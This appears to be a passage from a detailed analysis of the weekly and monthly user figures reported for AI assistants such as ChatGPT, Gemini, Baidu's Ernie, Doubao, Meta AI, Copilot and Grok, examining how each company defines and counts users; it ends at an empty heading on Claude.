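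Fry's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other dated figures. The two periods, counted back from 2 November, begin around 3 September, when OpenAI was still writing "more than 1 billion". Steady growth from then would have brought ChatGPT to about 1.1 billion in early October, but OpenAI had already reported 1.2 billion on 29 September. Rounding could explain the mismatch, since all the statements would be just about correct if ChatGPT had 1.04 billion weekly users on 3 September, 1.15 billion on 29 September and 1.24 billion on 2 November. Or Fry may have been describing growth in August and September, in which case the November figure was already a month old or the count had barely changed in October. Including Codex and ChatGPT Work in the September figure can't by itself explain a gap of nearly 100 million, because they had too few users.

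The figure had hardly changed by December. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report from an OpenAI press briefing, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying. If ChatGPT had gained 100 million users every 30 days since DevDay, it would have had more than 1.35 billion by the briefing. Either growth had slowed considerably or OpenAI was repeating an old number as a safe minimum.

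OpenAI's new total of more than 100 million paying subscribers includes business plans, while the more than 50 million it reported in February were consumer subscribers only, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Adding the nine million paying business users in February brings the earlier total to about 59 million, so the number has risen by about 70 per cent rather than doubling. Faisal also calculates that about one weekly user in twelve pays, but this is approximate because some subscribers don't use ChatGPT in a given week and so aren't counted in the 1.2 billion.

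By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users by 31 August, within a month of Friar's post. The later figures can't establish whether it already had a billion on the day of the post. DevDay took place 60 days after 31 July. If ChatGPT gained 200 million users in those 60 days, it began with about a billion, but "1.2B" could stand for anything from 1.15 to 1.25 billion, which puts the starting point between 950 million and 1.05 billion. None of the later statements explains what a user had to do to be counted or what "our models" covered.

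Product scope may become harder to define. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a review of the DevDay announcements, describes a new option that lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT plans inside other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners. A subscriber might spend a week's allowance in a partner's app without opening ChatGPT. OpenAI could reasonably count that person as a ChatGPT user or leave them out. Unlike an anonymous API user, the person has a ChatGPT account that OpenAI can recognise. Fry also said that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, after which a separate count for ChatGPT Work may not mean much.

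### The comparison with Facebook

AFP compared OpenAI's billion with Facebook's, which it incorrectly said came six years after the social network's launch. Facebook opened at Harvard on 4 February 2004 and announced a billion users in October 2012, which The News in Data counts as 103 months, or a little over eight and a half years. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and took about 44 months, assuming it passed a billion weekly users in the summer of 2026. AFP's mistake therefore made ChatGPT look a little over two years faster than Facebook, when the difference was nearly five years.

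Facebook's billion were monthly users, so a comparison on equal terms would favour ChatGPT even more. But far more people were online in the 2020s than when Facebook was growing, and Facebook was at first open only to students at one university. TikTok's international app also grew in the smartphone era, and its figure is for monthly users too. The News in Data gives 49 months as the time the app took to reach a billion, about five months longer than ChatGPT.

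## Google's monthly figure for the Gemini app

Google reports monthly users of the Gemini app, its AI assistant, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones. The assistant runs on Google's family of AI models, also called Gemini. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, usually announces the count on Alphabet's quarterly investor calls or at I/O, Google's yearly developer conference.

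| Date | Monthly users | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 400 million | I/O |
| July 2025 | More than 450 million | Second-quarter results |
| October 2025 | Over 650 million | Third-quarter results |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | Fourth-quarter results |
| 19 May 2026 | More than 900 million | I/O |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | Second-quarter results |
| 11 August 2026 | More than 1 billion | Post on Google's blog |
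| 28 October 2026 | "1B+" | Third-quarter results |

Most of these figures come from Google's transcripts of Pichai's remarks. The July 2025 figure is from Google's *Q2 earnings call*, and the October 2025 figure is from Google (2025). The February figure is from Pichai's *Q4 earnings call*, both May figures are from his *I/O 2026* (2026), and the 22 July figure is from his *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The exception is the August figure, which is from Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

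Alphabet's October earnings release refers only to "one billion users", while its October presentation specifies monthly active users (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) repeated the figure without saying it was monthly, so its readers could easily have taken it for the same measure as OpenAI's.

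The app gained 200 million monthly users between July and October 2025, more than in any other interval in the table. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025), Google credited its image generator, Nano Banana, with bringing in 23 million new users in September. That is about a ninth of the gain, though the generator may have attracted many more by late October.

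Growth since August 2026 is much harder to judge. Rijo calculates a rise of about 50 million between the July and October results, but this treats "1B+" as exactly one billion. Google had already announced more than a billion on 11 August, so the October figure doesn't measure growth after that date. In August, The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* described the app as adding 50 million users in a fortnight and Google as accelerating. The announcements of 950 million and one billion were 20 days apart, and if the first figure was for the end of June, the gain took about six weeks. At 50 million every 20 days, Gemini would have had almost 1.2 billion monthly users by 28 October, and Alphabet would probably have announced such a number.

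In response to Google's August announcement, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told The Verge that ChatGPT "hit a billion a week in July", The Next Web reports. This conflicts with the press reports that put the milestone in August and makes it more likely that Friar's figure of 31 July was ChatGPT's weekly count.

### What "the Gemini app" covers

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) comes closest to defining the Gemini app. In it, Google lists the services it calls "Gemini Apps" and notes that people also call them "the Gemini app". The list includes the website, the apps for Android phones, iPhones and Macs, and Gemini as the default assistant on Android phones. It also includes browser sidebars, Gemini in Chrome, Gemini in Google Messages in some places, and versions for cars, televisions and headsets. Gmail, Docs and Search are not on the list, although Gemini models run in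 all three.

Google wrote this list to explain how it handles people's data, and has not said that it uses the list to count users. Outside observers assume the count covers less. The Next Web takes the billion to cover only the app and the web interface, and 9to5Google assumes it covers the standalone app on Android, iOS and the web. Willison had wondered whether using Gemini in Docs or Gmail made someone a "Gemini user", but concluded that the count covers the phone apps and direct visits to the website. None of the three cites a statement from Google about what the count includes.

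Both the narrow and wide readings include the website and the phone apps, and exclude Gmail and Docs. Google also reports separate figures for some of its embedded assistants, which suggests that it doesn't include them in the Gemini count. In July 2026, for example, Pichai reported more than 140 million users of Ask YouTube, which answers questions about videos. Apple's voice assistant, Siri, is not on the list of Gemini Apps, although Google and Apple have announced that a future version will run on Gemini, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

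The two readings differ most on Chrome. Google introduced Gemini in Chrome on Android in August 2026, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), the same month it announced a billion users for the Gemini app. Chrome has more than a billion users. If 5% of a billion Chrome users tried Gemini there in a month, and half of them used Gemini nowhere else, a count that included Chrome would be 25 million higher. A count that follows the list can also grow whenever Google adds another device or browser to it.

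Google also doesn't specify in its announcements whether a month is a calendar month or a rolling window, or whether a user has to send a request or only open the app. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in August that Google had not defined a monthly active user.

Even a single use of a voice assistant is hard to define. Google warns in the privacy notice that Gemini may start by accident, when it detects a noise like "Hey Google" or when someone touches the phone in the wrong place. If Gemini responds, Google treats the input like any other for data purposes. Google hasn't said whether it also counts the phone's owner as an active user. If it does, one accidental activation in 30 days would be enough, so accidents could inflate a monthly count more than a daily one.

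The unit is also unclear. The title of the August post refers to "people", but Google could be counting accounts. Google also hasn't said whether it counts people who use Gemini while signed out.

### iPhones and Android phones

In August, Google gave one device-specific figure, more than 100 million "active users on iOS", the iPhone's operating system. The post doesn't give a period for this number. If it is monthly, like the headline figure, at least a tenth of Gemini's users are on iPhones. If it is weekly or daily, the monthly iOS number is larger.

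Some of the other 900 million use Gemini's website on a computer rather than an Android phone. Some may have both an iPhone and an Android device, so iPhone and Android users can overlap. Not everyone on Android got Gemini by default, and many would have looked for it anyway.

The iPhone figure still gives some idea of how much Android contributes. Worldwide, Android phones outnumber iPhones by roughly two or three to one. If people on both took up Gemini at the same rate, 100 million iPhone users would correspond to 200 or 300 million Android users. The other 600 or 700 million would have to come from the website and other devices, which seems a lot for an assistant that Google has built into phones. People probably take up Gemini at a higher rate on Android. This estimate assumes that the iPhone figure is monthly and not far above 100 million.

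The Next Web calls the iPhone figure the strongest Google released, because Google "owns no distribution" on iPhones and those users had to seek Gemini out. This is largely right, though Google can promote Gemini to the many iPhone owners who use its search engine, browser and email.

SiliconANGLE reports that Gemini has also been steadily replacing Google Assistant on Android, and that Assistant was due to shut down on Android phones and watches in September 2026. If Google counts use of the default assistant, someone who has set a kitchen timer by voice every evening for years becomes a Gemini user when their phone switches to Gemini, although their habits haven't changed. SiliconANGLE concludes that a meaningful share of Gemini's monthly users arrived through a default rather than a deliberate download. This is plausible, but Google hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm it.

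Google's statistic that 63 per cent of users talk to Gemini is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Google's wording includes people who both talk and type, although The Next Web reports that they talk "rather than type". Many of the 63 per cent may also be having long spoken conversations with Gemini instead of setting timers.

The way Gemini works on Android also makes it harder for outsiders to measure. According to the privacy notice, the Google app hosts Gemini on Android phones, even for people who download the Gemini app. A research firm that counts how often people open the downloaded app could miss those who start the assistant by voice. This may be one reason Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini is lower than Google's figure.

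### Daily users

In July 2026 Pichai said that Gemini's daily active users had tripled in a year, but didn't say how many there were. Rijo found no daily figure in the October results either. The last absolute numbers come from internal data that emerged in 2025 during the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to 9to5Google, court documents put Gemini's monthly users at 90 million in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025. *Gemini usage is exploding* (2025) gives 9 million daily users, apparently also for October 2024.

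With both a daily and a monthly figure, it is possible to work out how often the average user comes back. Adding up the daily counts for a month counts each person once for every day on which they were active. Dividing that sum by the number of monthly users gives the average number of active days per person:

average active days = days in the month × average daily users ÷ monthly users

With 9 million daily and 90 million monthly users, the average in a 30-day month is three days.

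Very different habits can produce an average of three days. All 90 million people might have used Gemini on three days each, or about 6 million might have used it every day and the other 84 million only once. If people's days are spread at random through the month, about 51 million people use the app in a typical week in the first case and about 26 million in the second. The monthly-to-weekly ratio is therefore about 1.8 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, even though the daily and monthly figures are the same. Even if Google published a daily count, readers could not calculate Gemini's weekly users from it precisely.

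Pichai's statement about growth gives some indication of how often people used Gemini. Between July 2025 and July 2026, monthly users rose from 450 to 950 million, or 2.1 times, while daily users tripled. If Google counted both in the same way throughout, the average number of days a month on which each user was active must have risen by about 40 per cent. If that average was still three days in July 2025, it was a little over four a year later, and Gemini had about 135 million daily users. However, the three-day figure is a guess, because Gemini had changed a great deal since October 2024.

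Requests grew faster than daily users. Pichai said at I/O that daily requests had risen more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Monthly users grew 2.25-fold over that year, so each was making about three times as many requests. If daily users tripled over roughly the same year (the periods differ by two months), requests per user per active day more than doubled, so more frequent visits explain only part of the increase. Google reported that queries tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, around the time Nano Banana became popular, so much of the increase may have come then. People who edit a picture often send several requests in a row.

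The antitrust case also produced an estimate by Google that ChatGPT had around 600 million monthly users in early 2025, according to *Gemini usage is exploding*. OpenAI announced 500 million weekly users on 31 March, which implies a monthly-to-weekly ratio of about 1.2. But this ratio compares a competitor's estimate with OpenAI's own count, and the two may cover different weeks of a period when ChatGPT was growing very quickly.

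Google does report weekly active users for at least one other product, Antigravity, its platform for building software with AI agents. Pichai put that figure at more than 2.4 million in July 2026. Without a weekly figure for Gemini, a billion monthly users could mean anywhere from about 250 million to a billion weekly users, as it could for any product.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google's largest AI audience is in Search, where it counts users of two features separately from those of the Gemini app. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. AI Mode lets people ask longer questions and follow up on them, much as they would with a chatbot.

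| Date | AI Overviews, monthly users | AI Mode, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 million, in the United States and India |
| May 2026 | Over 2.5 billion | Over 1 billion |
| July 2026 | No new figure | Over 1 billion |

The figure for AI Overviews is two and a half times the Gemini app's, but it covers a different kind of use. People who open the Gemini app or call up the assistant have usually decided to ask an AI something, while someone who searches for a pharmacy's opening hours may get an AI summary without asking for one, scroll past it and click on the pharmacy's website. Google calls the people in the AI Overviews count "monthly active users", but hasn't said whether they have to do anything beyond running a search that produces a summary.

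If seeing a summary is enough to be counted, the count depends mainly on how many people use Google Search and how often Google shows them summaries. Google could raise it by adding summaries to more kinds of search, even if nobody's behaviour changed. Some people certainly find the summaries useful. In July 2025 Google reported that AI Overviews were producing over 10 per cent more queries of the types that show them. This is evidence that the summaries affect how people search, but it doesn't show how many of the two billion read them.

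AI Mode is closer to an assistant. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, which suggests people use it for a different purpose. Much of its growth from 100 million to a billion users in under a year came from wider availability, since Google only expanded it globally in October 2025.

The latest figures for the Gemini app and the two Search features add up to about 4.5 billion, but their audiences overlap, so the number of separate people could be as low as 2.5 billion. Google has not published a total that counts each person once.

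The two Search features are also becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026 Pichai said that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one "seamless Search experience". A person might now read a summary they didn't ask for and type a follow-up question beneath it. If Google counts that question as use of AI Mode, the number of AI Mode users will include many people who didn't intend to use it.

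## Baidu and other Chinese companies

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, announced on 18 August 2026 that the Baidu App had 644 million monthly active users in June (Baidu, 2026). People were using the app long before it contained a chatbot. They use it to search the web and read a feed of news and articles. Baidu has built in AI features, including the chatbot Ernie Assistant, but the count presumably still includes people who open the app only to read the headlines. Only some of the 644 million use the AI deliberately. A reader could easily miss this because Baidu lists the figure under "AI-native Marketing Services", a heading within its "Core AI-powered Business".

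Baidu states in a footnote that its operational data come from internal management accounts and records "which have not been audited". Auditors rarely check user counts at any company, so this is no reason to trust Baidu's figure less than OpenAI's or Google's. Baidu doesn't specify in its results what counts as active use, or whether it counts people, accounts or phones. It gives each figure for a named month, always the last of the quarter, so it apparently uses calendar months. The results would therefore not show a low count in July or August.

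The app is losing users. It had 735 million in June 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, and 708 million that September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. It had 679 million in December and 655 million in March 2026, as Baidu (2026) reported in May. By September 2026 it had 604 million, according to 东方财富网's summary of Baidu's third-quarter results, *百度集团：第三季度AI应用收入26亿元* (2026). That was about 14.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Some of the decline in late 2025 may have been seasonal. Baidu described December's figure as flat on a year earlier, so the app must have had about 679 million users in December 2024 before climbing to 735 million by June 2025, but there was no such recovery in the first half of 2026.

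The app lost 40 million users between June and September 2026 alone. 凤凰网's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) links this to young people who now take their questions to rival chatbots or to the social app Xiaohongshu. That is plausible, but the article's evidence is a ranking of AI apps, not data on the people who left. Over the same period, the chatbot inside the app gained daily users, so the app's count can mislead even about whether use of Baidu's AI is rising or falling.

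### Ernie Assistant

Ernie Assistant's user count is closer to the number of people who choose to use Baidu's AI. Hwang, of the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that the Wall Street Journal had reported on 20 January 2026, citing unnamed insiders, that the assistant had passed 200 million monthly active users. Baidu confirmed this five weeks later in its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), which gives 202 million for December 2025, alongside the 679 million for the app.

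Hwang describes the assistant as part of both the search app and its PC version. By Baidu's own count, then, at most 30 per cent of the people who opened the app in December used the assistant that month. The share was lower if some of the assistant's 202 million users used it only on a computer.

The 202 million are users of Baidu's assistant, but not necessarily of Baidu's models. According to Hwang, people can choose between several models in the assistant, including Baidu's own and one from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, so some may have used only DeepSeek's model that month. If DeepSeek counted everyone its models "reach", the word OpenAI used in July, it could include those people too, and both companies would be counting them for using the same app.

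Baidu's May and August 2026 results contain no newer monthly user figure for the assistant. In the year to June 2026, its daily users rose 83 per cent and its daily rounds of conversation more than tripled, according to minutes of the August investor call published by LongPort, a share-trading platform. The average daily user therefore had at least 1.6 times as many rounds as a year earlier.

A count can't be calculated from a growth rate without a starting number. If monthly users had grown at the same steady pace as daily ones, they would have risen from 202 million in December to about 273 million by June. The June figure would be lower if daily users grew faster than monthly ones, as Gemini's did.

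According to the LongPort minutes, Baidu has also tied its AI search more closely to Ernie Assistant, so a one-off answer can lead into a conversation. This could raise the assistant's user count, just as AI Mode's could rise because Google joined it with AI Overviews.

### Wider and narrower counts of Baidu's AI users

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave a much wider measure on the investor call about the second quarter of 2025, when he said that the AI transformation of search had reached over 90 per cent of the Baidu App's monthly users in July. The app had 735 million monthly users in June, so that share would be more than 660 million people, over three times the assistant's count five months later.

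"Reached" could mean that Baidu had switched on the new kind of search for these users, or that each of them had seen at least one page with AI content. Neither requires much of the user. Li said that 64 per cent of mobile search result pages contained AI-generated content that month. If every search independently had a 64 per cent chance of producing such a page, someone who made only three searches in July would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing one:

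1 − 0.36³ ≈ 0.95

Almost anyone who searches is soon counted as "reached". As with Google's AI Overviews, the measure also depends on how often the company shows AI content. The share of pages with such content rose from 35 per cent in April 2025 to about 70 per cent by October. However, Yicai Global describes the October figure as covering pages with "AI-generated or model-prioritized content". This sounds broader than July's description, so some of the increase since July may be due to the wording.

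Baidu's figures for individual AI products are far smaller. AAP's *Baidu Wenku Enables 20M AI-Generated PowerPoint Presentations Annually in China* gives 97 million monthly users for the AI services of Wenku, Baidu's document platform. GenFlow, an agent that works in Wenku and in Baidu's online storage service, has more than 25 million, according to KrASIA. ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Highlights Massive AI Growth in Latest Financial Report* (2026) gives 6.74 million for Baidu Dazi, an agent for office work, after growth of more than 1,000 per cent in a month. That growth implies fewer than about 610,000 users the month before, so for a product this new, the choice of month affects the count more than the definition of a user does.

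Fortune (2025) reported, citing Baidu's data, that Ernie Bot, as the company then called its chatbot, had about 430 million users in November 2024. This was more likely the number of people who had ever signed up than a monthly count. If it were monthly, the chatbot would have lost more than half its users by December 2025, which fits badly with the growth in its daily use.

| What Baidu counted | Users | Period | Date |
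|---|---|---|---|
| App users reached by AI search | More than 660 million (calculated) | Month | July 2025 |
| Baidu App | 644 million | Month | June 2026 |
| Baidu App | 604 million | Month | September 2026 |
| Ernie Bot's "user base" | About 430 million | Not stated | November 2024 |
| Ernie Assistant | 202 million | Month | December 2025 |
| AI services in Wenku | 97 million | Month | Reported July 2025 |
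| GenFlow | More than 25 million | Month | Reported with second-quarter 2026 results |
| Baidu Dazi | 6.74 million | Month | Reported September 2026 |

The largest number in the table is nearly 100 times the smallest. The choice of figure also changes how Baidu compares with OpenAI. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in mid-December 2025, which is only about 1.3 times the Baidu App's monthly users that month, but almost 4.5 times Ernie Assistant's. The comparison with Ernie Assistant is better because both products are chatbots, but it understates ChatGPT's lead because it compares ChatGPT's weekly users with Ernie Assistant's monthly users.

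### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao

KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* contrasts Baidu, which put AI into an app people already had, with competitors racing to build new ones. Baidu's main Chinese rivals each have an AI app: ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has Doubao; Alibaba, best known for online shopping, has Qwen; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has Yuanbao. People who open one of these apps have usually decided to use an AI, so even a lenient count of the apps' users is more comparable to ChatGPT's count than the Baidu App's count is.

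| Assistant | Users | Period | Date | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Over 100 million | Day | End of 2025 | ByteDance |
| Doubao | 419 million | Month | September 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen | Over 100 million | Month | Around the end of 2025 | Alibaba |
| Qwen | Below 419 million | Month | September 2026 | QuestMobile's ranking |
| Yuanbao | Below 419 million | Month | September 2026 | QuestMobile's ranking |

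The company figures come from KrASIA. At the end of 2025, Doubao appears to have had about 100 million daily users, while Qwen appears to have had about 100 million monthly users. If the average Doubao user used it on ten days a month, 100 million daily users would mean about 300 million monthly users. Qwen is also the name of Alibaba's family of AI models, so, as with Gemini, it is unclear which products the figure covers.

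The September figures come from QuestMobile, a research firm that measures app use in China. 凤凰网 gives QuestMobile's number for Doubao and lists Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao as the next apps in the ranking, without numbers. Qwen and Yuanbao therefore each had fewer than 419 million monthly users, but these figures don't show how far behind Doubao they were.

A ranking by one firm has an advantage over the companies' own announcements because the firm can apply the same definition to every app, but its figures are outside estimates. Such a firm can generally detect that a phone has opened an app but not what the person typed, so QuestMobile probably counts each phone on which someone opened Doubao at least once in the month. That is a looser test than sending a message. A ranking of phone apps would also miss people who use the assistant only on a computer.

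The ranking covers only "AI-native" apps, those built around AI, which affects Baidu more than its rivals. 凤凰网 puts Baidu Dazi in tenth place and treats this as a sign of how far Baidu has fallen behind. The list apparently excludes Ernie Assistant because it is an embedded assistant. Ernie Assistant had 202 million monthly users nine months earlier, about 30 times the figure reported for Dazi. If it were included, Baidu would almost certainly rank much higher, though still well behind Doubao unless the assistant's audience had doubled since December.

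Doubao's daily and monthly figures give only a rough idea of how often people use it. ByteDance's minimum of 100 million daily users and QuestMobile's estimate of 419 million monthly users would mean that the average user was active on about seven days in a 30-day month. But the daily figure is some nine months older, and Doubao probably had more daily users by September, in which case the average was higher.

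### A largely separate population

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Some people there reach it with a virtual private network, software that hides a user's location, but nobody has a reliable count of them. Chinese people living abroad can use Doubao or Baidu. ByteDance also runs a separate assistant for other countries, Dola, so Doubao's count presumably includes few of ByteDance's overseas users. ChatGPT and the Chinese apps therefore draw their users from largely separate populations.

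ChatGPT and Doubao share few users, so their counts are easier to add together than those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which many people use side by side. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on 29 September 2026, and the monthly number must be at least as high. Adding Doubao's 419 million gives at least 1.6 billion monthly users for September, less the small overlap. This total combines OpenAI's own count with an outside estimate for Doubao.

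News reports partly blamed cheaper Chinese models for OpenAI's missed target of a billion weekly users. Those models may have won users in other countries. But because the two markets are separate, people who took up Doubao in mainland China were unlikely to have been ChatGPT users, so its growth there probably explains little of the shortfall.

ChatGPT has nearly three times as many weekly users as Doubao has monthly ones, but it may not have the larger share of the population it can reach. Doubao's monthly users are equivalent to 30 per cent of mainland China's roughly 1.4 billion people. To match that share among the 6.8 billion people elsewhere, ChatGPT would need about two billion monthly users, or 1.7 for every weekly user. If its actual ratio is lower, Doubao has the larger share. The required ratio would be somewhat lower if the calculation excluded people without internet access,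 who are a larger share of the population outside China, and people in the other countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

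## Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic

Meta announced a billion users for its AI assistant more than a year before OpenAI or Google did. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in May 2025 that the assistant, Meta AI, had one billion monthly active users across the company's apps, according to NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*. The News in Data calculates that Meta AI reached a billion 20 months after launch, compared with about 41 months for Gemini and 44 for ChatGPT. McKay's *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users* notes that the assistant had 500 million monthly users in September 2024, so half of the growth came in the last eight months.

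Very little of this growth can have come from the Meta AI app, which Meta released on 29 April 2025, according to iAfrica. The next day, Meta (2025) reported "almost 1 billion monthly actives" for the assistant. Nearly all of them must have used it elsewhere, mostly inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

An embedded assistant like this can gather users quickly because nobody has to install anything or sign up. Someone who opens WhatsApp to write to a sister can put a question to Meta AI in the same app, out of curiosity or by touching the wrong button. Meta's audience is so large that even rare use adds up. In the third quarter of 2026 its apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users, as Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Suppose the same 3.64 billion people came every day, and each had a 1 per cent chance per day of doing whatever Meta counts as using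 the assistant. The share of them counted over 30 days would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 950 million people. Over seven days the share would be 6.8 per cent, or about 250 million. An assistant that each person used once in a hundred days, on average, would therefore have nearly a billion monthly users but only a quarter as many weekly ones. Real use is less even than this, because some people talk to Meta AI every day and others never do, so the true monthly-to-weekly ratio is probably lower.

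Meta doesn't appear to have published a definition of use. iAfrica notes that Zuckerberg did not separate people who actively used the chatbot from those who came across it passively in one of Meta's apps. Counting everyone who saw the assistant's button would probably have given a figure far above a billion, so Meta must have required something more, but it could have been a single tap. Zuckerberg told shareholders that a billion "doesn't seem like it's at scale for us", which makes sense because Meta's apps reach more than three times as many people every day.

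Meta had given no newer total by 12 October 2026, according to The News in Data. Nine days later, Zuckerberg spoke to investors about a different product, Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in August or September (reports differ). Veiga writes that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reports this as 10 million users, but the number of accounts would include anyone who signed up and never came back.

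Meta's silence about how many people use Meta AI could mean that use has stalled, but it doesn't prove it. Twitter, for example, stopped publishing its monthly user count some time after it peaked at about 336 million in early 2018.

### Microsoft's Copilots

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for a consumer chatbot, an assistant for office work, a programming tool and several specialised products. Its announcements mix users, subscribers and seats (licences an employer buys for its staff).

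| What Microsoft counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Users of AI features in any Microsoft product | 900 million a month | October 2025 |
| Users of the Copilot family | More than 150 million a month | October 2025 |
| Use of the consumer Copilot | No number; daily use nearly tripled in a year | January 2026 |
| Paid subscribers to GitHub Copilot, the programming tool | 4.7 million | January 2026 |
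| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant | 30 million | April–June 2026 |

The two monthly figures come from an investor call on which Microsoft described the Copilot family as covering "information work, coding, security, science, health, and consumer". Microsoft appears not to have published a newer total for the family. It did not explain whether someone who uses one Copilot for code and another for email counts as one user or two.

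Microsoft's figure of 150 million users, like its earlier figure of 100 million, combines consumers with businesses, so nobody outside the company can work out the consumer chatbot's share. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* reports that Nadella, the chief executive, said daily use had nearly tripled but gave no number of users. TechSpot cites 100 million monthly users as the last public figure, although Microsoft had updated it to 150 million three months before the article appeared.

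Microsoft's best-documented figure is the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats. In January 2026 it had sold 15 million, or one for every 30 of its 450 million business subscribers (Foley, 2026). The number rose to 20 million in April (Directions on Microsoft, 2026) and to 30 million in the following quarter, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*.

Seats measure sales, and an employee who has one may never open Copilot. Directions on Microsoft adds that many customers were getting 20 to 40 per cent off the list price of $30 a month, so employers may have bought seats for people who had little need for them. But the count excludes consumers and everyone who uses the free Copilot Chat at work. Microsoft told investors that there were "multiples more" Copilot Chat users at work than paid seats. The number of people who use Copilot at work could therefore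 be well above the number of seats, even if many seats are unused.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Microsoft's seat count is its number of paying business users, which was more than nine million in February 2026. Microsoft had at least 15 million seats, but ChatGPT's total audience was many times larger than that of all the Copilots combined.

Microsoft also reports that "interactions" rose sevenfold in the year to spring 2026. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) explains why this figure is hard to use. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, records an event for every prompt and every response, so one chat produces many events. It also records automatic actions, such as Word summarising a document. Microsoft gave no starting number, so the sevenfold rise could be from one million events or from one billion.

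The 900 million may include people who only opened a document that Word then summarised automatically. If so, the figure is more comparable to Google's count for AI Overviews than to OpenAI's count for ChatGPT.

Microsoft's figure of 900 million also makes it more likely that OpenAI's July 2026 count of one billion left out people who use its models only through other companies' products. Many of Microsoft's AI features run on OpenAI's models. If a third of the 900 million used such a feature in a given week, and half of those people didn't use ChatGPT that week, including them would have added 150 million to OpenAI's count, and OpenAI would probably have announced 1.1 billion. Both fractions are guesses, but even much smaller ones would add tens of millions.

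### Grok

Grok is the assistant of xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk that also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. Both now belong to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which published figures for them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 20 May to sell shares to the public.

SpaceX reports there that Grok and X together had over 1.3 billion "supported accounts" active in the twelve months to 31 March 2026. These included about 550 million monthly active users, of whom about 117 million "used Grok's AI features". OpenAI's phrase in July, "more than one billion active users", doesn't specify a period, so SpaceX could have used it too by counting over a year.

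The News in Data notes that the filing does not explain how SpaceX counts use of Grok inside X, so it is unclear what someone has to do there to be counted among the 117 million. People on X can open a chat with Grok, tag it in a public reply so that it answers in the thread, or press a button to have it explain a post. Everyone else who reads the thread also sees Grok's answer, but SpaceX seems to require a more deliberate action than reading, because otherwise the count would probably be much closer to 550 million. Pressing the button once in a month may still be enough. SpaceX probably counts accounts, because it presents its monthly users as a subset of active accounts.

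The 550 million includes people who use Grok's own app or website and never visit X. Social Media Today treats all 550 million as X users and concludes that around 21 per cent of them use Grok. The filing's summary doesn't give the number of people who use only Grok, but if it were 30 million, X would have 520 million users, of whom 87 million, or 17 per cent, used Grok.

The number of Grok users rose 31 per cent in three months, from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million in March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. Over the same period the combined total for Grok and X rose by a similar number, from 520 to 550 million. New people may have come for Grok, or existing X users may have started using Grok features while others joined X for different reasons.

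SpaceX doesn't treat users as the main measure of its AI business. The filing's table of operating data lists subscribers for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, but for AI it lists the electrical power of its computing centres, in gigawatts.

Fortune (2026) compares the share of users who pay. Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers, or 1.6 per cent of the 117 million monthly users, while about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025. The ChatGPT percentage is probably a share of weekly users, because OpenAI publishes weekly figures. If Grok had two monthly users for every weekly one, its subscribers would equal 3.2 per cent of its weekly users, and the gap would shrink by about half.

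A more recent figure, from October 2026, covers only Grok Bot, an agent that SpaceX launched in August to carry out tasks across apps and websites. Osmonbekov reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September. The figure counts users over the same period as OpenAI's, but it excludes people who don't pay or who only chat with Grok, so it can't be used to update the 117 million.

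### Claude

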